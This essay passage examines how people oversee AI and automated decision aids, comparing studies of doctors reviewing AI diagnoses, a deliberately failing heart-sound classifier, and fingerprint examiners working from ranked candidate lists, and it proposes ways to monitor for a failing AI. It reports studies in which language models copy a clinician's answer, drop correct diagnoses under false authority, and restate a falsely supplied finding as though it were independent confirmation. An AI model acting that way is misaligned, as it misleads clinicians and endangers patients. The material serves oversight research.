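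Two physicians scored each answer out of 19 without knowing whether it came from a doctor or the AI. Each of the three possible diagnoses could earn five points: one for being plausible, two for the supporting findings and two for the opposing findings. The final diagnosis and the next steps could earn two points each. Everett and colleagues call these four points the "clinically actionable" part of the score.

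The 27 doctors in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system before answering. The 43 in the independent-first group answered using ordinary resources such as Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, and kept or revised them after reading the AI's response.

| | Doctors without AI | Independent-first | AI-first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
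| Answers scored | 146 | 146 | 108 | 30 |
| Average time per case | n/a | 688 seconds | 631 seconds | n/a |

The score without AI comes from the independent-first group's first answers. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from doctors reconsidering their answers.

### A small advantage for seeing the AI first

The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. The difference in time was not significant either. It grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, but all six were in the independent-first group, so that comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups.

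The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the clinically actionable part of the answer, which covers the decisions that matter most to a patient. That difference is about a third of a point out of four. Scores for the rest of the answer were almost identical.

The p-value of 0.026 makes the evidence for this advantage look stronger than it is. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and the researchers used a simple t-test that treated cases as independent, although each doctor had worked on several. Besides order, the groups differed in how they got the system's comparison of the two sets of answers. The independent-first group was supposed to see it automatically, though the system failed to show it in 10% of cases, while the AI-first group could choose whether to see it. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

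If the advantage of seeing the AI's answer first is real, it makes sense given how well the AI scored. The independent-first group's clinically actionable scores rose by 14.9 points after they read the AI's response, with increases in 52 cases and decreases in 12. But doctors averaged 75% and the AI 87%, so a doctor who keeps part of their own answer will on average score slightly lower. This gives an organization that only wants the highest average score some reason to show the AI's answer first.

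The results from Everett and colleagues do not show whether doctors catch more of the AI's mistakes when they see its answer first. The study planted no errors and did not report separately on cases where the AI was wrong, so readers cannot calculate how often doctors corrected it. The AI-first group could have scored 85% largely by adopting the AI's answers.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, reported what happened when the AI was wrong. They asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and then gave a final answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

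In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%), so a good deal of overreliance remained even when physicians answered first. In 15 of the 17 cases where they gave up the right answer, they had judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer. These numbers are small, but recording the first answers made it possible to identify each case where a physician switched from right to wrong. A hospital that sent every initial disagreement to adjudication would have had a chance to correct all 17. If the physicians had seen the model's answer first, nobody would have known that they could get those questions right.

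Doctors also leave out good advice from AI. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 physicians write treatment plans for the kinds of questions that general doctors send to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but physicians with AI still scored below the leading models alone, and they often omitted appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they used it, even though the scoring penalized inappropriate actions. The physicians and the model evidently missed different things. A treatment plan can include both sets of ideas, so a doctor who writes one independently does not have to choose between their own answer and the AI's, as they would with a single diagnosis.

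### When the AI reads the doctor's answer

Doctors in the independent-first group gave their first answers without the AI's influence, but those answers influenced the AI's. The prompt told the model to analyze the case before considering the doctor's answers. However, those answers were already in its input, and the person running the sessions noticed that the model's supposedly independent analysis often resembled them.

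Everett and colleagues compared 29 AI responses from each group, matched by case, to check whether seeing a doctor's answer affected the AI's answer. The AI's list of five diagnoses included all three of an independent-first doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI had not seen any doctor's answer, and 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's answer. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss, although the sample covered only two of the six cases and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

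The AI-first group may have done better because the independent-first doctors held on to their own answers, or because the AI partly copied those answers and gave worse advice as a result. The trial cannot separate these explanations because the researchers scored the AI's own answers only in the AI-first group.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the effect on a larger scale, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight models at various reasoning settings. They gave each model a case alone and then with a clinician's reasoning. They also ran GPT-4o on data from the earlier trial. GPT-4o shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician in 8.3% of runs when given the case alone, and in 79.4% when also given the clinician's reasoning.

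Whether it helps to show a model the clinician's notes depends on the clinician. When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, all 21 model versions became more likely to include it, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of that gain was repetition. When the clinician's list left it out, the models became less likely to include it, by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, even though a clinician who has missed the diagnosis is the one who most needs a different opinion.

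Newer models lost less accuracy when the clinician's input was wrong. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. But even these models repeated some of the harmful next steps that Lopez and colleagues put in the clinician's notes. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9% of those that expert raters thought could cause death. In the three models tested, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered some of the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of good input.

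Having the AI answer first does not fully protect its answer from a doctor's influence if it can revise that answer later. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then showed each model a wrong diagnosis attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbors with no medical training. Every model was less accurate when the wrong diagnosis was attributed to clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. The two messages also differed in other wording, but a check on GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source still found a gap of about seven points. When models abandoned a correct diagnosis, they switched to a wrong one more often than they declined to answer, although they were allowed to decline.

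A revised answer can also come with a misleading explanation. In a pilot experiment by Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Claude Opus 5 answered yes-or-no questions about medical images and then received a false finding. It gave up a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding came as a quotation from a radiologist, and in 1 of 13 when it came from an image-analysis tool. In one case it first described both sides of the diaphragm as normally curved, but after the false quotation it reported that the normal curve was lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A radiologist who read only the second description would take it for independent confirmation. The experiment was very small, and the radiologist and tool findings differed in format as well as source.

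An AI that copies the doctor raises φ just as a doctor who copies the AI does. Software can easily prevent both kinds of copying, at least in the first round, by sending the case to the model without the doctor's answer, storing both answers, and only then showing the doctor and the model each other's answers. Some doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial unintentionally took the first of these steps when they broke the rules and pasted in the case without their own answers.

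### What doctors thought of the two orders

Doctors liked both orders about equally.

| Share of doctors who agreed | AI-first | Independent-first |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed working with the tool | 96% | 98% |
| Found it a valuable collaboration | 100% | 95% |
| Would use it in their daily job | 96% | 95% |
| Felt more confident in their diagnoses after seeing its recommendations | 96% | 97% |

The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, seemed to find the AI less useful when they answered first. Perhaps a critique of one's reasoning is more useful than a list of confidence figures, or perhaps people who volunteer for a trial of AI diagnosis are inclined to like the AI. Either way, answering first isn't always unpopular. The extra confidence is less reassuring in the independent-first group, because the AI was more likely to agree with them when it had been given their answers.

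A third of the independent-first doctors wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required case and answers, though they all changed some of their answers after reading its response. Among the AI-first doctors, 11% wrote nothing extra. The independent-first group also more often thanked the AI or talked to it like a colleague, with remarks such as "Yes, that is a great thought".

### Planted errors and doctors trained in AI

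Training is an alternative to changing the order of work, since doctors who know how language models fail might catch more of the models' errors. A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got unaltered recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

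Doctors offered the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the 73.3% covers all six cases and the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those three were roughly 23 points lower.

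The result shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. Every participant had taken the course, so there is no comparison to tell whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse.

### Automation bias or wrong information?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information caused it. A textbook with errors would also lower doctors' scores, and nobody would call that automation bias. A hospital needs a more accurate AI if wrong information is the only problem, but if doctors stop checking once a machine has answered, the hospital can also change how they work.

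The design of the trial supports the critics. In the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) say they will treat a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. By that standard, any harm from wrong advice counts as automation bias, whatever caused it. The gap also combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice, because both groups had AI advice.

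A group without AI would show how much of the gap came from the flawed set lowering scores and how much came from AI raising them in the other group. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' study scored 75% without AI on a very similar scoring scheme. If the doctors in Pakistan would have scored about the same without AI, the flawed set left their scores roughly unchanged, and most of the gap came from the help the other group received. This comparison is only suggestive because the doctors differed and the cases may have too.

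Another useful comparison group would receive the same wrong advice from a person. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) came close to this. In the study, 265 physicians, about half of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice attached. Human experts wrote all the advice, which was accurate for six X-rays and wrong for two, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. The radiologists rated advice labeled as AI lower in quality but followed it about as much as advice labeled as human.

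This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu on one point, since the harm did not depend on doctors believing the advice came from a machine. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and doctors may now see AI differently. A doctor might also stop looking for evidence after hearing from a colleague, and so fail to check under either label.

Studies could test for automation bias more directly by recording what doctors look at. Reading fewer test results or looking up less when the model's diagnosis comes first would be evidence of it. Studies could also plant some errors that the case notes plainly contradict and others that only a specialist could spot. Accepting the first kind suggests that doctors did not check, but they may accept the second kind only because they did not know better.

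Recording doctors' first answers also helps explain their errors. Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave up 17 correct first answers, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain their mistakes. Switching may still have been reasonable, because the model was right more often than they were, and a doctor who defers to a usually reliable adviser will sometimes be wrong without being biased.

The cleanest test would give all doctors the same wrong advice and change only how they encounter it, for instance by having half of them answer first. If those doctors lost fewer points to the same errors, wrong information alone could not explain the drop. A trial of a behavioral nudge, which steers people without removing any options, could test the same thing if both groups received the same errors. Qazi and colleagues next tested a nudge in their 2026 trial with 72 physicians.

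## Physicians and a heart-sound classifier that stops working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) used an AI that kept getting worse to compare two orders of review: seeing the AI's answer first and making an independent judgment first. They expected people who judged first to catch more of the AI's errors, partly because cognitive forcing had worked in the 2021 food experiment, but the results did not support this.

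The 48 participants classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, mostly by listening for murmurs. Eighteen (37.5%) were final-year medical students, although the article calls the participants physicians. Another 19 were residents, who work under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. On average, participants rated their skill at this kind of listening 3 out of 5. The researchers collected the data between October 2023 and May 2024, so attitudes to AI may have changed since.

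Each participant classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, and half the recordings in each block were abnormal. The 24 people in the AI-first group saw the AI's verdict, "normal" or "abnormal", before they heard the recording. The 24 in the independent-first group listened, answered and rated their confidence before they saw the verdict. They could then replay the recording before giving a final answer. The researchers edited the verdicts so that the AI was right on 90% of recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. They told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing.

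### Right answers lost at the revision step

The accuracy of final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the independent-first group scored 52% and the AI-first group 65%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The AI was wrong on every recording in that block, so the groups' scores are also their correction rates.

The independent-first group's unaided answers, however, did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. From the second block on, participants' final answers were less accurate than these unaided answers. The procedure therefore produced independent judgments, many of them correct, but participants abandoned some of the correct ones after seeing the AI's verdict.

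The loss is easiest to follow in the last block, where there were two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one. The AI disagreed only with participants whose first answer was right, so switching to its answer could only do harm. Schlicker and colleagues graph the accuracy of the first answers but don't state the averages. If the average was 75%, the average participant would have started with 7.5 right answers out of ten and finished with 5.2, giving up about three in ten of the right ones. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, seldom changed an answer after seeing the AI's.

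Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: people with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. In the first block, participants scored 81% with an AI that scored 90%, so they would have scored higher by accepting every verdict. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than unaided people, so no block met both standards.

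### Few people noticed

Only six of the 48 participants volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed (ten in the AI-first group and eight in the independent-first group). Some of those 18 might have said so even without a change, and the experiment can't rule this out because it had no comparison group with an AI that stayed reliable.

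Participants failed to notice that the AI had stopped working, even though they often overruled it. The AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, so the average score of 58% means that participants contradicted it on nearly six recordings out of ten. Their trust in it, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 3.40 in the first block to 3.03 in the last.

Trust has been slow to respond in other experiments too. *CRiDiT* (2026) tracked people's trust in an AI over 144 interaction steps and found that trust largely failed to respond when the AI got worse. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, had 80 people judge whether images contained more orange or blue pixels, with help from an automated assistant. Over 300 images, the assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants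 learned the right answer after every image, but neither group's trust followed the assistant's accuracy. Those who started with a reliable assistant trusted it more throughout, and their scores depended more closely on its accuracy, which suggests that they relied on it more. Doctors seldom get such prompt feedback, and this result gives little reason to think that it would be enough to keep their trust in line with an AI's accuracy.

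### Did the doctors blame themselves?

Schlicker and colleagues' explanation is that the participants doubted their own judgment before they doubted the AI. In the independent-first group, participants became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers did not become less accurate. The drop in confidence was significant by the third block, while the drop in trust in the AI became significant only in the fourth. People who lose confidence in themselves while still trusting the AI have a reason to switch to its answer.

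Earlier research makes this plausible. *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that people's confidence in themselves, more than their confidence in the AI, determined whether they took its advice. People often blamed themselves for bad results and kept relying on an AI that performed poorly. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) likewise argues that too little self-confidence, as well as too much trust in the AI, may lead people to accept wrong advice. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates depended less on the AI.

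But the evidence that confidence fell faster than trust is weak. Participants rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only after every fifth, and the trust ratings varied much more from person to person. A drop in confidence would reach statistical significance sooner even if both fell at the same rate. From the first block to the last, confidence in the final answers fell by 0.35 points and trust by 0.37. Schlicker and colleagues call these findings exploratory.

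The advertised accuracy of 96% may have mattered more. Suppose a doctor who is right 75% of the time believes that figure and assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to their own. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.89

The doctor should therefore switch. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60%, the same calculation gives 0.33, and switching will be wrong two times out of three. The doctor's reasoning is still sound, but it relies on an outdated accuracy figure.

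In principle, the doctor could find this out by counting how often they disagree with the AI. If the AI is 96% accurate, this doctor should expect to disagree with it on 27% of recordings, but in the last block they would disagree on 75%. However, a high count shows only that one of them is doing badly. Without the right answers, the doctor can't tell which, and someone who has just read that the AI is 96% accurate will tend to suspect themselves.

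*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports a similar pattern among people predicting whether speed daters would want to meet again. When participants knew nothing about a model's accuracy, they judged it partly by how often it had agreed with predictions they felt sure of, and relied on it less if it had often disagreed. In a second experiment, with 466 people, the researchers revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 predictions. After that, earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect on how much people relied on the model overall. Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagree with a model they know is accurate may conclude that they are bad at the task. Their participants learned how the model had done on the predictions they had just made, whereas participants in the heart-sound experiment had only a test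 result, which was out of date by the second block.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people trusted a machine's predictions more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the percentage as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. Schlicker and colleagues gave all their participants the same accuracy figure, so their experiment can't show how much the figure affected trust. A comparison group given no figure, or warned that the AI's accuracy might change, would have helped.

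If low confidence is the problem, making people more confident might help. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates that raising people's confidence from low to high could improve joint human-AI performance by 51.6% when people rely on the AI too much. But the estimate assumes perfect control over people's confidence, which the paper calls unrealistic. A more confident doctor would also reject more good advice while the AI was still working.

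### How reliable is the result?

The independent-first group's 12.5-point deficit in the last block is the most surprising result, but it is not reliable evidence by itself that answering first does harm. With 24 people in each group and scores that varied widely, the averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in the independent-first group's favor to 27 points against it. Schlicker and colleagues found a significant interaction (p = 0.037), which means that the gap between the groups changed over the four blocks, not that the gap in the last block is reliable. The groups hardly differed over the whole experiment, so the independent-first group probably did slightly better at some point before the last block.

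The same interval is better evidence against a large benefit. If answering first strongly protected against an AI that is always wrong, the independent-first group would probably not have finished 12.5 points behind.

Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so the AI's decline coincided with practice and fatigue. The recordings also differed between blocks, although the researchers had used a pilot study to help choose sets of similar difficulty. Unaided answers stayed about equally accurate across blocks, so fatigue or harder recordings probably don't explain the whole fall in accuracy. But with 24 people and ten recordings per block, the experiment could have missed a moderate decline in unaided accuracy.

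Participants saw graphs of each heart sound while it played. In the last block, the researchers deliberately paired each sound with graphs from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was broken. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the AI's errors. The independent-first group saw the same mismatched graphs before and after the AI's verdict, so the mismatch alone doesn't explain why its members changed right answers to wrong ones. But it may have made them less sure of what they had heard, and so more willing to switch.

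An AI that is wrong every time is also unusual. Real failures are often subtler. Doctors normally have other information about the patient, which could make an error easier to spot, but they have less time and more distractions. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people can make good independent judgments and then abandon them, but we can't use it to predict how often this happens in a hospital.

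### Keeping the first answers

In this experiment, the final answer replaced the first one. A procedure that kept both could work like this:

1. The reviewer answers before seeing the AI's answer, and the software locks that answer.
2. The software shows the AI's answer. The reviewer can add a second answer and a reason, but can't change the first.
3. If the first answer differs from the AI's, the case goes to adjudication, even if the reviewer now agrees with the AI.
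4. The software tracks how often first answers differ from the AI's, across all reviewers.

The last step could detect a failing AI that individual reviewers miss. The table shows how often reviewers' first answers would differ from the AI's if they were right 75% of the time and made errors independently of the AI.

| Block | AI right | First answers that differ from the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
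| 2 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 75% |

Final answers give a weaker signal. According to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), medical AI can deteriorate when a hospital changes its equipment, scanning protocols or mix of patients, and checking its output by hand takes too much time and expertise. The radiologist's final report has therefore been used as a stand-in for the truth, which works badly if the AI influenced the report. In the last block, treating the independent-first group's final answers as the truth would have given an estimate that the AI was right 48% of the time, when it was never right. First answers that were 75% accurate would have given an estimate of 25%.

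*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with AI "judges" that grade the work of other medical AI, such as software that writes up consultations. Clinicians would audit a random sample of cases, and a cumulative-sum chart would keep a running total that rises with each disagreement and falls with each agreement, but never below zero. For the heart-sound classifier, a hospital might add 0.6 for a disagreement, subtract 0.4 for an agreement and investigate when the total reached 5. At the normal disagreement rate of 30%, the total would tend to fall back to zero. At 50% it would take about 50 cases to reach the threshold, and at 75% about 14. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real failure.

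Reviewers may disagree with the AI more often because the AI has got worse or because the cases have changed. Having two reviewers independently answer some of the same cases would help to tell these explanations apart. Harder cases would probably make the reviewers disagree more with each other as well as with the AI, whereas a fault in the AI would leave their agreement with each other about the same. An alarm should start an investigation but not automatically switch off the AI, because an AI that flags urgent cases may be a safeguard.

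Schlicker and colleagues did not test a procedure like this, because they recorded the first answers only for their own analysis. Reviewers who know that their first answer will stay on record might listen more carefully or try to guess what the AI will say, so their first answers could be more or less accurate than those in this experiment.

The first answer should not automatically become the final one either, because changing an answer usually helps when the AI is good. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 ear images, first on their own and then three months later with an AI that was 95% accurate. With the AI, they corrected 384 of their earlier errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Some of those changes may have come from looking again, but making the first answers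 final would have kept all 384 errors.

The procedure would also take a lot of work. Someone has to examine every case without the AI's help, and even in the first block, when the AI was at its best, 30% of cases would go to adjudication. A hospital could save time by asking for locked first answers on only a random sample of cases. That would still show whether the AI was getting worse, but it would not protect the patients outside the sample.

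## Hiding the AI's confidence, reasons and identity

Locking a first answer works only if the reviewer can produce one without the AI, and in some jobs nobody can. A police examiner can't compare a crime-scene fingerprint by hand with the millions of prints in a database, so a computer has to pick the candidates, and the examiner sees some of its output before judging anything. But a police force can hide or delay parts of that output, such as the order of the candidates and the score beside each one. Organizations can do the same with AI tools that display a confidence score, a rationale (the reasons for an answer) or a label naming the source.

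### Ranked lists of fingerprints

An Automated Fingerprint Identification System, or AFIS, picks the candidates. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how it works. The system maps the points where ridges end or split in the crime-scene print and searches its database for similar maps. It returns a list of candidates with scores, the most similar first. An examiner then typically compares the top 10 to 20 with the crime-scene print and decides whether any came from the same finger.

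Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of the list affects that decision. They published the experiment in a journal the following year with two colleagues. They gave 23 fingerprint examiners a total of 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each, or 55,200 comparisons, as part of the examiners' normal casework. Some lists included the true match, which the researchers put in one of four positions, from first to last.

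The position of the true match affected how often examiners missed it, by ruling it out or calling the comparison inconclusive. False matches were more likely at the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the true match was further down. Position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) adds that examiners in this experiment spent longer on whichever print was at the top. The score attached to the true match did not affect the examiners' decisions.

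Looking hardest at the top of the list is sensible when the system is good. But Gibb and Riemen warn that if a system puts 95% of the matches it finds in first place, examiners may skim or skip the rest of the list. Those who do will miss many of the other 5%. Misses are already more common than false matches. In an FBI study that Gibb and Riemen cite, examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of prints from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5% of prints from the same person.

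### Shuffling the list and removing the scores

Some examiners have proposed shuffling the candidates and removing the scores, so that nobody knows which print the computer ranked highest. Gibb and Riemen say that the Dutch national police are considering this but that it needs more research.

Shuffling the list could make an examiner's work take much longer. Suppose the system puts 95% of matches first and spreads the rest evenly over the other 14 places. An examiner who works down the list and stops at the match will make 1.4 comparisons on average. If the list is shuffled, the average is eight. An examiner who has to compare all 15 prints spends no extra time on a shuffled list, and requiring all 15 comparisons would also keep examiners from stopping too soon.

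A bigger worry is that shuffling could increase misses. In a ranked list, the true match is usually at the top, where examiners look hardest. Shuffling moves most matches down the list, where examiners look less carefully. It will help only if examiners give every candidate the same attention when they know the order is random, and Dror and Wertheim's experiment can't show whether they would. A police force could find out by planting known matches in shuffled and unshuffled lists and comparing the misses.

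The evidence for removing scores is weaker. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to act as examiners using face recognition software. Participants saw a surveillance photo of a robber alongside three candidate faces, to which the researchers had randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, they rated the face with the top score as more similar to the robber (4.21) than those with the middle (3.58) and bottom (3.20) scores. But when asked which candidate, if any, was the robber, they chose the three about equally often.

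The candidate with the highest score always appeared first, so the higher similarity ratings may reflect position rather than score. Participants were also not paying close attention, as only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen. The scores might have had more effect on people who noticed them.

Irrelevant information about the candidates had a clearer effect. In a second task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one as having served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% picked the candidate said to have committed similar crimes, although as far as the researchers knew all three were innocent. Software can hide a criminal record without depriving the examiner of anything useful, because the record has no bearing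 on whether two faces match. Hiding a similarity score, which does have a bearing on the match, takes away information the examiner could use.

### Documenting the evidence before seeing the suspect

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. His print was unusually similar, but the later review attributed the error partly to confirmation bias. Crime-scene prints are usually partial and smudged, while prints on file are much clearer. An examiner who looks at both together may notice a feature in the clear print, think they see it in the smudged one, and count it as a point of agreement, even though it came from the suspect's print.

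Linear sequential unmasking prevents this by controlling the order in which the examiner sees information. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) explains that the examiner starts with the evidence itself, not with the suspect or a theory of what happened, and then moves from the less biasing information to the more biasing. According to an account it quotes, the FBI laboratory moved towards this approach at least partly in response to the findings about Mayfield.

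*Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* (2014) describes a test that followed such a sequence. Examiners first saw only the crime-scene print. They marked its features and how clear each part was, and recorded whether it was good enough to identify someone, good enough only to rule people out, or useless. Unless they had judged it useless, the software then showed them the comparison print, and they recorded a conclusion and how difficult the comparison had been.

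This differs from independent-first judgment. An examiner who has seen only one print can't say whether it matches another, so they commit in advance to a description of the evidence instead of an answer. Reviewers of AI output could do the same when a full first answer would take too long. For example, someone checking an AI's summary of a contract could note the payment terms and notice period from the contract before reading the summary. That would make it harder to read the AI's version into the contract afterwards.

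The Dutch police combine sequential unmasking with several independent examiners. One launches the search and another judges the list of candidates. If that examiner finds a match, two more each analyze the crime-scene print before they see the proposed match, and neither can see the other's work. If they disagree, three others analyze the prints separately and then discuss them. If those three can't agree, the most cautious opinion stands. If a search finds nothing, another examiner tries again.

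The two examiners who verify a match see one proposed print instead of a ranked list, so its rank can't sway them. But they can presumably work out that a colleague thought it matched, because only proposed matches enter their queue. To address a similar problem in face recognition, Stewart and Kukucka discuss including people known to be innocent, such as someone who died before the crime. If the police added known non-matches to the verification queue, examiners could no longer assume that a print probably matched. The police would also learn how often each examiner approved a false match.

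Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch police see error rates similar to those in the FBI study, so misses are still much more common than false matches. Without a comparison group of examiners working without the safeguards, it is hard to say how many errors of either kind the safeguards prevent. Sequential unmasking also doesn't prevent errors caused by features that prints from different people really share, and such near-matches become more likely as databases grow.

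### Confidence scores

Many AI systems give a confidence score with each answer, and a reviewer can use it to decide which answers to check most carefully. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 have a score of 96% and 200 have a score of 66%. If the scores are calibrated, about 32 of the 800 answers and 68 of the 200 are wrong. A reviewer who checks only the 200 will see about two thirds of the errors while checking a fifth of the answers.

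Showing the scores can also make a reviewer miss more errors among the other 800. Suppose a reviewer who can't see the scores corrects 60% of the errors in both groups. A reviewer who sees them checks the doubtful answers more carefully and corrects 75% of the errors there, but hurries through the rest and corrects only 25%.

| | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, doubtful answers | 41 | 51 |
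| Errors corrected, confident answers | 19 | 8 |
| Errors left, doubtful answers | 27 | 17 |
| Errors left, confident answers | 13 | 24 |

The total number of corrections hardly changes (60 against 59), and the reviewer has probably saved time. But most of the remaining errors have high confidence scores, so whoever uses the answers next is unlikely to question them. If the AI is overconfident on unfamiliar cases, as it may be after a hospital changes its scanners, more of its errors will be in the group the reviewer hurries through.

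A score can also change how confident reviewers are. Someone who would have been 60% sure of a diagnosis may report 90% after seeing that the AI agrees and is 97% confident. The 90% may be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the diagnosis is right, but it no longer reflects only the reviewer's own evidence. A colleague who later combines it with the AI's 97% will count the AI's judgment twice. Reviewers will also report high confidence both in cases they understood and in cases where they went along with the AI, so an organization that uses low confidence to choose cases for adjudication will miss the second group. It can avoid this by asking for the reviewer's confidence before showing the AI's, as Schlicker and colleagues did in the heart-sound experiment.

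Yet hiding the score while showing the answer can make people too confident. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which people decided whether two photos showed the same person. Some saw the software's similarity score, and others saw only its verdict, which doesn't show whether a match was clear or borderline. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to say that the photos matched, and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

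The software in those experiments was right about every pair, so participants could have scored 100% by always agreeing with it, but none did. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a score helps people catch errors. They do suggest that an organization should usually show both the answer and the score or hide both. The red triangles in the veterinary X-ray experiment support the same conclusion, because they led radiologists to treat a tiny difference in the AI's confidence as a large one.

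Software can also use the AI's confidence scores without showing them to anyone. It could send low-confidence answers to two reviewers, or allow more time for them, while showing each reviewer only the case. It should mix some high-confidence cases into the same queue, or reviewers will learn that the cases there are doubtful. This keeps much of the benefit of the scores, although reviewers might look even harder if they knew an answer was doubtful.

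### Reasons that persuade and reasons that can be checked

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, studies three forms of AI rationale: highlighting the parts of the input that mattered most, explaining the answer in ordinary prose, and setting out step-by-step reasoning. Sun also distinguishes plausibility, how coherent and understandable people find an explanation, from faithfulness, how closely it reflects what the model did. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and it may then give people unjustified confidence in a wrong answer.

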